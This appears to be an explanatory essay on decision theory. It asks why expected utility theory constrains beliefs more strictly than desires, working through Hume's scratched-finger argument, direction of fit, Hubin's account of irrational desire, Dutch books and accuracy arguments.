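# Can desires be irrational? Why expected utility theory judges beliefs more strictly than desires

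## What expected utility theory requires of beliefs and of desires

Expected utility theory is the standard account in decision theory of how a person should choose when she does not know for certain what her choices will lead to. Roughly, she should pick the option that would best satisfy her desires on average, given her beliefs. The theory places stricter requirements on beliefs than on desires. Beliefs have to obey definite rules and can also go wrong by failing to fit the evidence or the facts, while desires only have to be consistent with one another. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is justified, and about whether a desire, like a belief, can be mistaken or irrational in itself.

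Expected utility theory came to allow for different desires fairly late. Buchak's *Decision Theory* begins the history with Blaise Pascal, who in 1654 valued a gamble at its average payoff in money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should instead average "utility", meaning the satisfaction that money brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer. He used the same formula for everybody, the logarithm of total wealth. But people may get different amounts of satisfaction from the same sum, and they want many things besides money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out a person's own utility function from her preferences, so the theory no longer needed a common formula.

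### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person prefers one option to another when she considers it more desirable, and she is indifferent between them when she considers them equally desirable. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly she wants it compared with the others.

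In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that moves a person to act, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, not just pleasure or self-interest. A soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades may be doing what has the most utility for her.

Suppose someone is leaving the house and has to decide about an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.3. She hates getting soaked, she likes a dry walk with free hands best of all, and she finds an umbrella a mild nuisance to carry. These utilities describe her:

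| | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the credence that it will result. In symbols, if an act A leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ in the states S₁, …, Sₙ, then

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ),

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7. Leaving it comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. The theory recommends the option with the greatest expected utility, so she should leave the umbrella at home, though only just. If her credence in rain rose above one third, the advice would reverse.

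### The rules for credences

The first rule, probabilism, is that credences must obey the axioms of probability. Every credence must lie between 0 and 1, inclusive. A logically necessary proposition, such as that it will either rain or not rain, must get credence 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain must therefore have credence 0.7 in no rain. Schwarz gives the example of someone who breaks the rule by having credence 0.6 in each.

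Conditionalization is the rule for changing credences in response to evidence. When a person learns E, her new credence in a proposition should be her old credence in it given E, which is her old credence in the two together divided by her old credence in E. Suppose that before opening the curtains, the woman with the umbrella had credence 0.24 in dark clouds with rain and 0.16 in dark clouds without rain, so her credence in dark clouds was 0.4. If she opens the curtains and sees dark clouds, her credence in rain should become 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4 and leaving it only 4, so she should take it, even though her utilities have not changed.

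Philosophers defend both rules partly by appeal to bets that would bring a sure loss and partly by appeal to the accuracy of credences.

### The rules for preferences

Few people can tell by introspection whether an outcome has utility 6 or 7 for them, so the theory's rules for desires apply to preferences, which are easier to identify. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version has four main axioms about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability.

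- Completeness. For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot say how a job in Leeds compares with a job in Lisbon, not even that they are level, violates it.
- Transitivity. If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. A person who prefers coffee to tea and tea to milk should prefer coffee to milk.
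- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Violating it would mean, for example, refusing every gamble between death and $10, however small the chance of death, although people cross roads to pick up a dropped $10 bill.
- Independence. If she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C at least as much as a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C, whatever C and p may be. If she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she should prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home to a coin toss between Amsterdam and staying at home.

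All four rules have critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers reject completeness as a demand of rationality because they think rationality governs the judgements a person has and does not oblige her to have one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that she be able to fill in the gaps in her judgements without breaking the other rules.

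The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to Independence. One ticket is drawn from a hat containing 100. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34 · U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

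Allais's subjects want more money and dislike the risk of getting none. Those who call them irrational argue that their two preferences between gambles are inconsistent, not that they want the wrong things. The four axioms support only criticisms of this kind.

### What a representation theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious one, for choices where the probabilities are not given. From preferences that satisfy his longer list of axioms, one can derive a single probability function that represents the person's beliefs and a utility function that represents her desires.

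In the umbrella example, we can assign getting soaked a utility of 0 and a dry walk with free hands a utility of 10. We then offer the woman a lottery between these two outcomes and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If that happens when the chance of the better outcome is 0.7, carrying the umbrella on a dry day has utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The same procedure gives a utility for everything else she cares about.

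The choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary, however. Schwarz compares them with the two fixed points on a thermometer. Celsius and Fahrenheit put the zero in different places and use units of different sizes, but they describe the same temperatures. Likewise, if U represents a person's preferences, so does a · U + b for any positive number a and any number b. Doubling all the umbrella utilities and adding 5 changes the expected utilities of the two options from 6.7 and 7 to 18.4 and 19, which leaves the same option ahead. A change of scale must preserve the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, not just their order. Lowering only the best outcome, from 10 to 9, would keep the order the same, but the expected utility of leaving the umbrella would drop to 6.3, below the 6.7 for taking it.

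A utility of 7 means nothing by itself, so it does not show that the woman wants an outcome intensely, or that she wants it more than her neighbour does. Two people could have identical preferences over holidays, including lotteries over them, even if one sees the options as ranging from torment to a dream come true and the other sees them as ranging from bad to slightly less bad. Credences, by contrast, have a fixed scale on which 1 means certainty for everyone.

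Philosophers dispute how much we can learn about a real mind from a representation theorem. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that would not make it one. Similarly, a person whose preferences obey the axioms has the same preferences as some possible maximizer of expected utility, but we need a further argument to show that she has that maximizer's beliefs and desires. Buchak distinguishes the view that utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from the view that it is only a convenient summary of preferences. If utility is psychologically real, we can ask directly whether a utility is irrational, but if it only summarizes preferences, the question has to be about the preferences.

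### A preference for ruin

The axioms permit very strange preferences. Suppose a woman would rather lose her home, her savings and her friends than get a scratch on her finger, an example adapted from David Hume. Her utilities are 0 for the scratch, 5 for losing all three and 10 for an ordinary day, and she ranks every lottery over these outcomes by its expected utility.

Her preferences are complete, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. They are transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. They are continuous. For example, ruin is exactly as good to her as an even chance of a scratch or an ordinary day, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two options with the same third outcome in the same proportion adds the same amount to both, which cannot change which one she prefers.

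Her credences may also be flawless. Offered certain ruin or a 60 per cent risk of a scratch, she chooses ruin, because the risk has an expected utility of 4, which is less than that of ruin. If the risk falls to 40 per cent, its expected utility rises to 6 and she chooses the risk. She knows what ruin involves and makes no error in the arithmetic. She therefore meets the theory's requirements better than a person of ordinary tastes who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee, because those preferences form a cycle.

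That verdict follows because completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence are all structural requirements. A structural requirement is a rule about which attitudes a person may hold together, whatever their subject matter. A substantive requirement is a rule about whether an attitude suits its object, the evidence or the reasons there are. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain break a structural requirement whatever the weather. A person who stands in a downpour with credence 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain satisfies probabilism, and we can fault her only by appealing to the weather. Since the axioms are structural, no fact about ruin or scratches could make the woman violate them.

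The philosopher Stephen Darwall had made a similar distinction using the term "relative rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, Darwall held that someone who fails to take the necessary means to her own ends breaks a requirement of coherence, but that this implies nothing about what she has reason to do. The woman who signs away her house to protect her finger meets that requirement, whether or not she has any reason to sign.

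### Where beliefs and desires part company

Some desires are open to outside criticism. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, such as most people's desire for a headache to stop. An instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else, such as a person's desire for a hammer in order to hang a picture. If she is wrong about what hammers do, her desire for one rests on an error.

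The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule in 1965 for how such desires depend on beliefs. The desirability of a proposition, which is Jeffrey's measure of how welcome the news would be that it is true, is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its credence given the proposition. In symbols, where p₁, …, pₙ are the ways in which p could be true,

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · Cr(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ) · Cr(pₙ | p).

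Schwarz describes a person with two intrinsic desires, to be free of pain and to be admired. This person assigns utility 5 to having both, 1 to being admired but in pain, 0 to being neither admired nor in pain, and −5 to being in pain and not admired. Her credence that people will admire her is 0.9 if she is in pain and only 0.05 if she is not. The expected utility of being in pain is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and that of being free of pain is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25, so on balance she wants to be in pain. If she learned that people in pain get no more admiration than anyone else, the expected utility of being in pain would drop to −4.7 and she would want to avoid it, although the four utilities she started with would be unchanged.

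Expected utility theory does not open those four numbers to criticism. They specify everything she cares about for its own sake, and in Schwarz's account any possible credence function is compatible with any possible assignment of such numbers. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, call the standard theory "paradigmatically Humean" because in it a person's most fundamental preferences do not respond to her beliefs and lie outside rational scrutiny.

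Expected utility theory judges beliefs more strictly than intrinsic desires, but the difference is easy to overstate. Probabilism, like transitivity, only constrains how a person's attitudes fit together, so it allows someone to start out nearly certain that it never rains. But conditionalization requires a person who learns something to change her credences by a definite amount, and credences can also be more or less accurate. When it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than a credence of 0.2. Nothing outside a person's own attitudes can require her to change her utilities for the things she wants for their own sake, or make those utilities more or less accurate. The woman with the finger can learn all there is to know about bankruptcy and still assign ruin a utility of 5 without being mistaken by the theory's standards.

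The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expected utility theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside both which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, supplies much of what the theory leaves out about beliefs, starting from the idea that beliefs are supposed to represent how the world is. But philosophers disagree about whether desires must meet any further standards. Buchak mentions two that a utility function might have to meet: the strength of a person's desires should track what would in fact satisfy her, or it should track what is good. Verdejo's *Norms for pure desire* reports a widespread, broadly Humean consensus that desires as such are subject to no rational norms, and argues against it.

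Expected utility theory can also leave desires unjudged without approving of them. Schwarz describes a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into doing things that hurt and degrade her. She wants to please the partner, and what she does may serve that desire well. If we defined utility as her welfare, we would have to say that she chooses badly given her goals, when the problem is the goals themselves. If utility instead measures whatever she actually wants, we can say that her choices fit her desires and still say that she should have different ones.

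## Hume's scratched finger and the argument that no desire is contrary to reason

The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger is a milder version of an example in David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Nor would it be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he admitted was a lesser good to a greater one. He thought that whatever is wrong with these preferences, they are not unreasonable. He was not recommending any of them, or defending selfishness in particular.

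### The argument in the *Treatise*

Hume rejected the old view that reason and passion compete for control of a person, who is virtuous to the extent that reason wins. By "passions" he meant both emotions and desires. One of his arguments was that reasoning alone cannot motivate action. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts or go to market, and without such a desire, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Learning that one thing causes another does not affect what a person does if she is indifferent to both. Reasoning can direct an impulse but cannot produce one. Since only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, Hume concluded that reason cannot oppose a passion either.

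Someone could accept all of that and still think that some desires are irrational, even if reasoning alone cannot change them. Hume's other argument addresses this possibility, because it concerns what can be contrary to reason at all. Its first premise comes from a later part of the *Treatise*, and the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood, so a thing can be contrary to reason only if it can be false.
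2. A thing can be false only if it represents something and fails to match it.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. Therefore a passion cannot be false.
5. Therefore a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

Hume supported step 3 by comparing anger with bodily conditions. He wrote that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall does. A person's belief that she is six feet tall can be wrong because it is about her height, but her height itself cannot be wrong because it is not about anything.

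The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Step 3 is hard to accept as Hume stated it. People are usually angry at someone about something, and a desire for tea is about tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories hold that a desire is always for some conceivable state of affairs. If Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether drinking a cup soon would satisfy her desire, or whether owning a cup she never drinks would. Her height is not something that can be satisfied. Later defenders of Hume have mostly kept his conclusion and revised this step.

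### Passions that rest on false judgements

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on the false belief that something exists, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end because she is wrong about causes and effects. The philosopher Donald Hubin illustrates both cases in *Irrational Desires* (1991). A man may want to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, or want to keep back from the edge of a precipice because he believes the edge is likely to turn into whipped cream. Hume held that in such cases, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion.

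Hume's evidence was that a passion based on a false judgement ends when the judgement is corrected. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that he is wrong. The longing was an instrumental desire, and his intrinsic desire for a pleasant taste does not change. The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch has no such false belief to correct.

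Hubin points out that Hume conflated falsehood with irrationality. Suppose someone buys a mango on the advice of a friend who is nearly always right about fruit, and it turns out sour. Her belief that it would be sweet was false but perfectly reasonable, and her desire for the mango was reasonable too. If a desire can inherit irrationality from a belief, the belief must itself be irrational, whether or not it is false.

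### Direction of fit

The usual modern replacement for step 3 comes from an example Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list says butter but he puts margarine in his basket. If the detective has written "butter", he can correct his record by changing the word. The man has to correct his own mistake by changing what is in the basket, rather than by crossing out "butter" on his list.

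Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, should match the world, whereas a desire, like the shopping list, is satisfied when the world matches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares beliefs with declarative sentences and desires with imperatives. "Shut the door" is not false when the door is open. A defender of Hume can therefore grant that Nora's desire represents her drinking tea. If she gets no tea, her desire is unsatisfied, but it has not misrepresented anything.

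The idea that beliefs should match the world and the world should match desires is still a metaphor, and Michael Smith tried to replace it with a psychological account, beginning with *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He compared how a belief that p and a desire that p respond when a person has a perception with the content that not-p. The belief tends to disappear, while the desire tends to endure and dispose her to make p true. Suppose a woman believes there is milk in the fridge and also wants there to be. When she opens the door and sees none, she stops believing there is any but still wants some and is inclined to go to the shop.

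David Sobel and David Copp object in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) that beliefs and desires do not reliably behave like this. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road who sees what looks like a puddle ahead has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she knows the appearance is an illusion. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start losing. By Smith's test, the driver's belief seems too persistent to count as a belief, and Sue's desire seems too easily lost to count as a desire.

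Smith's defenders could reply that a tendency may have exceptions, but Sobel and Copp make the more serious objection that his account is circular. A perception drives out a belief only if the person believes the perception is accurate. So Smith must either rely on the notion he is trying to explain or accept the wrong verdict about the driver. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define belief and desire by their direction of fit. It is less of a problem for the Humean argument, which needs only the weaker claim, which Sobel and Copp do not deny, that a person can know that p is false and still want p without making a mistake.

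Other philosophers state the difference in terms of norms, an approach Alex Gregory defends over Smith's in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012). According to Leonard Paar's *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (2025), Gregory proposes that a state is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives the person a subjective reason (roughly, a reason from her own point of view) to make P the case. On this account, even the woman's preference for ruin gives her a reason of a kind to protect her finger, which suits the Humean. But it is odd to start from a definition of desire in terms of reasons when arguing that no norms apply to desires. The common view, as described in Lauria and Deonna's *Introduction* (2017) to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, already includes a rule about how to treat one's desires, namely that it would be wrong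 to change a desire merely because it is frustrated.

Direction of fit shows that a desire is not mistaken just because what is desired is not the case. Humeans often draw the stronger conclusion that a desire cannot be mistaken at all, but Anscombe's shopping list example does not support it. She placed the mistake in the man's performance on the condition that the mismatch between list and basket "and this alone" constitutes a mistake. If the man writes "peanuts" on his list when cooking for a guest with a peanut allergy, and then buys them, the basket matches the list but the list is still bad. The Humean can answer that the list is bad only because the man also wants his guest to survive. That may be right, but it is a further claim about where standards for lists come from, and it does not follow from the fact that lists are not records.

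### Intentions and fears

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anscombe's own contrast as one between practical thought, the kind involved in acting intentionally, and "speculative" thought, the kind an observer has. This is not the contrast between desire and belief. An intention resembles the shopping list at least as closely as a desire does, because it is not true or false, and if a person fails to carry it out, the failure is in what she does.

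Yet we often criticise people's intentions as irrational. A woman may intend to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and also intend to spend all of it in Lisbon. Or she may intend to catch the six o'clock train and believe she will miss it unless she leaves by five, but not intend to leave by five. Neither set of intentions contains anything false.

Hume could reply that such a person must have a false belief somewhere, for instance that she can be in both cities at once. Hubin describes a case in which that reply fails. A gambler knows that the events in a series are probabilistically independent, so earlier results have no effect on later ones, and he cares only about winning as much as he can. Yet he bets in a way that would make sense only if the events were not independent, for instance by accepting worse odds on black because red has come up five times running. Nothing is wrong with his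 beliefs or his desire to win, but his bet is irrational. Hubin concludes that "a thing need not be representational to be contrary to reason". If Hubin is right, step 1 of Hume's argument is false.

Hubin considers whether Hume could count the bet as a choice of insufficient means, which Hume lists as one way of being unreasonable. But Hume's description of that fault includes deceiving oneself about causes and effects, and the gambler is not deceived. Some philosophers would deny that such a gambler could exist. If a person's beliefs and desires are just whatever makes the best sense of his behaviour, then a man who bets as though past spins matter believes that they do. But anyone who thinks people can fail to act on what they know will find the case easy to imagine.

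The intentions and the bet are irrational because they break structural requirements on how a person's attitudes fit together. The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch breaks no such requirement. The intentions and the bet therefore refute the principle that only what can be false can be irrational, but they don't settle whether a single intrinsic desire can be irrational.

Fear is a closer comparison, because people criticise a single fear for having the wrong object. Fear of a charging bull is reasonable, for example, but fear of a harmless house spider is not. Hume, who counted fear among the passions, would say that the frightened person has misjudged the spider. But many people with a phobia sincerely say that the spider cannot hurt them and remain terrified of it. Hume said that a passion disappears when we recognise that the supposition behind it is false, but their fear persists with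 no false judgement to explain it. Hume could still insist that this fear is just an unpleasant condition, like being sick. Most people, however, including many who have such fears, think it is irrational because the frightened person knows the spider is harmless.

This is a problem for Hume's argument whether or not fear represents anything. If being afraid of a spider involves representing it as dangerous, then at least one passion represents something, and step 3 is false. If fear represents nothing, then step 1 is false, because something can be unreasonable without representing anything.

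Desires may not be open to the same criticism as fears. We can define danger without mentioning fear, since a thing is dangerous if it is likely enough to do harm. The matching standard for desires would presumably be that a thing is worth wanting, and Humeans doubt that anything is worth wanting independently of what people actually want. Some philosophers disagree, including those who hold that a desire is an appearance of goodness. Gregory also disagrees, and argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that desires are a kind of belief about normative matters.

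### Hubin's definition of an irrational desire

Hubin rejects Hume's argument but thinks Hume's position is substantially correct, and he explains more carefully than Hume did what it would mean for the position to be wrong. He opens by asking, "Desires can be crazy, but can they be irrational?" His answer depends on several definitions.

A basic desire is, roughly, an intrinsic desire, one that is not motivated by any other desire the person has. How the desire arose does not affect whether it is basic. For example, someone who at first turned on taps only to get a drink might come to associate taps with cool drinks so strongly that she now wants to turn them on for its own sake. Her desire to turn on taps would then be basic.

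A desire is noninstrumentally irrational if it is open to rational criticism that does not depend on the effects of having it. A desire to watch the late show every night may be irrational because it gets in the way of things the person wants more, but that is an instrumental criticism. Intrinsic irrationality is a stricter condition, since an intrinsically irrational desire would be irrational whatever else the person believed or wanted.

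Hubin also calls a desire "rationally impotent" if its irrationality prevents it from making it rational to act on the desire. People who call a desire irrational usually want to establish this. If someone tells the woman that her preference for ruin is crazy but agrees that it gives her good reason to sign away her house, he has conceded most of what the Humean wanted. Hubin holds that no basic desire can be rationally impotent if it is logically possible to satisfy. He leaves out impossible desires, such as the desire to prove a theorem that has no proof, because nobody in the dispute was arguing about those.

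Hubin defends what he calls a Neo-Humean view, which allows that a person may have reason to drop a basic desire, or cultivate a new one, because of how the change would affect the satisfaction of her desires overall. But while she has a basic desire, it counts in favour of acts that would satisfy it.

Hubin argues against the philosopher Richard Brandt, who proposed that a desire is irrational if it would not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind in an ideally vivid way. The proposal appeals to anyone who thinks the woman has simply failed to imagine what ruin would be like. Hubin replies with the example of a man who wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. His reaction would show that he is squeamish, but it gives him no reason to order something else while he still wants the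 tripe. Likewise, a person's wish to spend her life with someone might not survive learning every thought he has ever had, but she is never going to learn them.

Sometimes the facts do discredit a desire. Hubin imagines an investor who wants shares in Megamotors because she does not know that the price is about to crash. She should not buy them, but Hubin thinks this is because she wants to make money and the shares would lose it. Brandt's test establishes only whether a desire would disappear in the light of the facts, not whether it ought to, which is what matters. The examples seem to me decisive against Brandt's test as a test of which desires give reasons.

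Other critics appeal to a standard outside the person, such as whether the thing she wants is worth wanting. Hubin accepts that such standards exist, and he thinks some things are morally or aesthetically desirable in themselves. But every set of desires fails some standard we could construct, and every consistent set meets some standard we could construct. A critic therefore has to show that reason requires us to use her standard rather than another.

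Even if there were an objective standard of desirability, desires that failed to meet it might not be irrational. In a note, Hubin suggests that a desire for something undesirable would be better described as mistaken, like a false belief held on good evidence. He admits that the difference may be only verbal. Someone who thinks that desires have to match what is valuable will naturally add that desires which fail to match give no reasons for acting. Still, the claim that a desire is mistaken needs different support from the claim that it is irrational.

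Hubin claims only that the attacks he considers fail and that critics need to offer a better theory. But Hubin accepts at least one standard of practical rationality himself, since he calls the gambler irrational for failing to do what would best satisfy the gambler's desires given his beliefs. If critics must show that reason requires their standard, Hubin should have to show that it requires his.

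### Sugden's reading of Hume

The economist Robert Sugden (2006) argues in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* that Hume denied that actions can be rational at all. Many readers instead take Hume to have held that a choice is rational if it best satisfies the person's desires given her beliefs, which would make him a forerunner of expected utility theory.

The main evidence is a passage in the third book of the *Treatise*, which Sugden quotes in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* (2021). There Hume argued that "passions, volitions, and actions" alike cannot be true or false, so none of them can be contrary to reason or conform to it. Even when an action results from a false belief, Hume wrote, we can call it unreasonable only in "a figurative and improper way of speaking". On this reading, Hume can answer the case of the gambler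 by saying that the man's bet is not irrational, however little money it makes him.

Sugden connects this with Hume's view that a desire is a feeling that draws a person towards the idea of some object. Decision theorists often treat preferences instead as attitudes to propositions, which makes a clash between preferences look like a logical inconsistency. Two feelings may conflict, but Sugden sees no clear sense in which someone who has both has made an error.

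Hume also expected such feelings to change with circumstances. In his account, one mental state brings on another by association, so a person wants a thing more when it is nearby, and wants a dish more when the table is beautifully laid. Sugden gives the example of someone who normally prefers tea at breakfast but one morning smells another person's coffee, which brings back a happy memory, and chooses coffee. He can truthfully say that he prefers tea, meaning that he usually wants it more, but his desire for coffee that morning needs no correction. Expected utility theory, by contrast, assumes that a person brings a settled ranking to each choice.

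Hume did not always keep to this view. When he discussed justice, he said that people who take a smaller benefit now over a larger one later make a short-sighted error and go against their true preferences. Sugden argues that Hume's theory of mind gives him no basis for saying so. Camillia Kong, in *Hume and Practical Reason* (2013), notes that it has become increasingly common to read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason, but offers a non-sceptical reading.

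Expected utility theorists cannot use Hume's argument to exempt desires from criticism and also keep their axioms. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee. These preferences cannot be true or false, just as the woman's preference for ruin over a scratch cannot be. If that is enough to show that she is not irrational, then the coffee drinker is not irrational either, and transitivity is not a requirement of reason. An extreme Humean, who holds that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational, can accept this result. A moderate Humean, who thinks that some combinations are irrational but no single preference is, has to give up step 1 and find another reason for treating single preferences differently.

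## A rain forecast and the reasons why degrees of belief face stricter rules

A moderate Humean who wants a reason to treat single preferences differently might look to the rules for credences, because philosophers have developed detailed arguments for them. If those arguments depend on something that beliefs have and desires lack, they provide a reason for judging beliefs more strictly in expected utility theory. But the difference looks arbitrary if the arguments would work just as well for desires.

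### Bets that lose whatever the weather

Owen has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not, although probabilism requires the two to add up to 1. Suppose he cares only about money and thinks a bet's fair price is the prize multiplied by his credence that he will win. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to him, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so Owen gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If his credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from him for 80 cents and collected $1.

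Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose credences obey the probability axioms. Owen could avoid the loss by never betting, but Armendt (1993) argues in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the bookmaker only illustrates a fault Owen already has. Together, the two tickets are certain to pay $1, yet Owen values them at $1.20 as separate bets, though he would value a dollar bill at $1. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". He finds the idea in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that it would be absurd for a person's choice to depend on the form in which the options were offered to him.

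The argument assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone, and critics such as Frederic Schick have questioned this. Owen might think 60 cents a fair price for either ticket on its own, but refuse to pay more than 40 cents for the second once he holds the first. He would then pay no more than $1 for the pair, and the bookmaker would make nothing. To rule this out, we need a further premise about Owen's preferences, namely that holding one ticket should not change what the other is worth to him.

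If Armendt is right, Owen's fault also resembles that of someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee. A trader could exploit that person too, by charging a cent for each swap from one drink to the next, over and over. The betting argument therefore supports the same kind of requirement for credences and preferences, and gives no reason to be stricter about credences.

### Closeness to the truth

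James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument does not involve bets. If it rains, the ideal credences are 1 in rain and 0 in no rain. If it stays dry, they are 0 in rain and 1 in no rain. We can measure how far someone's credences are from the ideal with the Brier score, which squares the difference for each proposition and adds the results.

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
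|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Owen can therefore work out, without looking at the sky, that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate than his own. Decision theorists say that these credences dominate his.

A graph with credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis shows why this happens. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it does not. The pairs of credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between those points. Owen's pair is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends. A pair already on the line cannot move closer to one end without moving further from the other.

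According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the result extends to larger sets of propositions and to any measure of accuracy that is continuous and "strictly proper". A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. If we added up Owen's errors without squaring them, the total would be 1 whether or not it rained. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also score 1, so he would have no reason to switch to them. But that measure is not strictly proper, because someone with credence 0.7 in rain who used it would expect to do better by being certain of rain.

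Joyce later defended strict propriety by arguing that, for any credences that obey the axioms, there is some possible body of evidence to which they are the only rational response. They could not be the only rational response if the person who had them thought that other credences were just as good. Philosophers still dispute this defence. Ben Levinstein raises a different problem: the importance of being accurate can depend on how the world turns out. The accuracy of a woman's beliefs about a man's well-being matters a great deal if she meets him and falls in love with him, but hardly at all if they never meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein showed that a measure with weights that vary in this way is no longer strictly proper, and that the argument for probabilism then fails.

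The argument also relies on the premise that it is irrational to have credences when other credences are sure to be more accurate. It is not obvious what gives this requirement its authority, and *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* rejects the suggestion that logic does. Still, the requirement is plausible for anyone who accepts that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. Without that assumption, 0.52 and 0.50 would just be distances from two arbitrary points.

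### What would have to play truth's part for desires

A similar argument about utilities would need an ideal utility for each outcome, so that we could measure how close a person's own utilities come to it. What actually happens cannot set that ideal, because then everyone ought to want rain whenever it rains.

Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, proposes a target for instrumental desires, such as wanting a painful massage only because it loosens tight muscles. On his account, a person's intrinsic desires determine how good each complete outcome is for her. The "actual value" of an option is the value of the outcome that would result from it, and an instrumental desire is more "apt" the closer its strength is to that value.

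For the woman with the umbrella, the actual value of taking it is 6 if it rains and 7 if it stays dry, while the value of leaving it is 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Suppose her degree of desire is 8 for taking it and 5 for leaving it. Her squared error is 4 + 25 = 29 if it rains and 1 + 25 = 26 if it stays dry. Desires of 6.5 and 5 would have a lower error of 25.25 in either case, so they dominate hers. Williams proves that desires are dominated unless they match the expected utilities given by some probability function.

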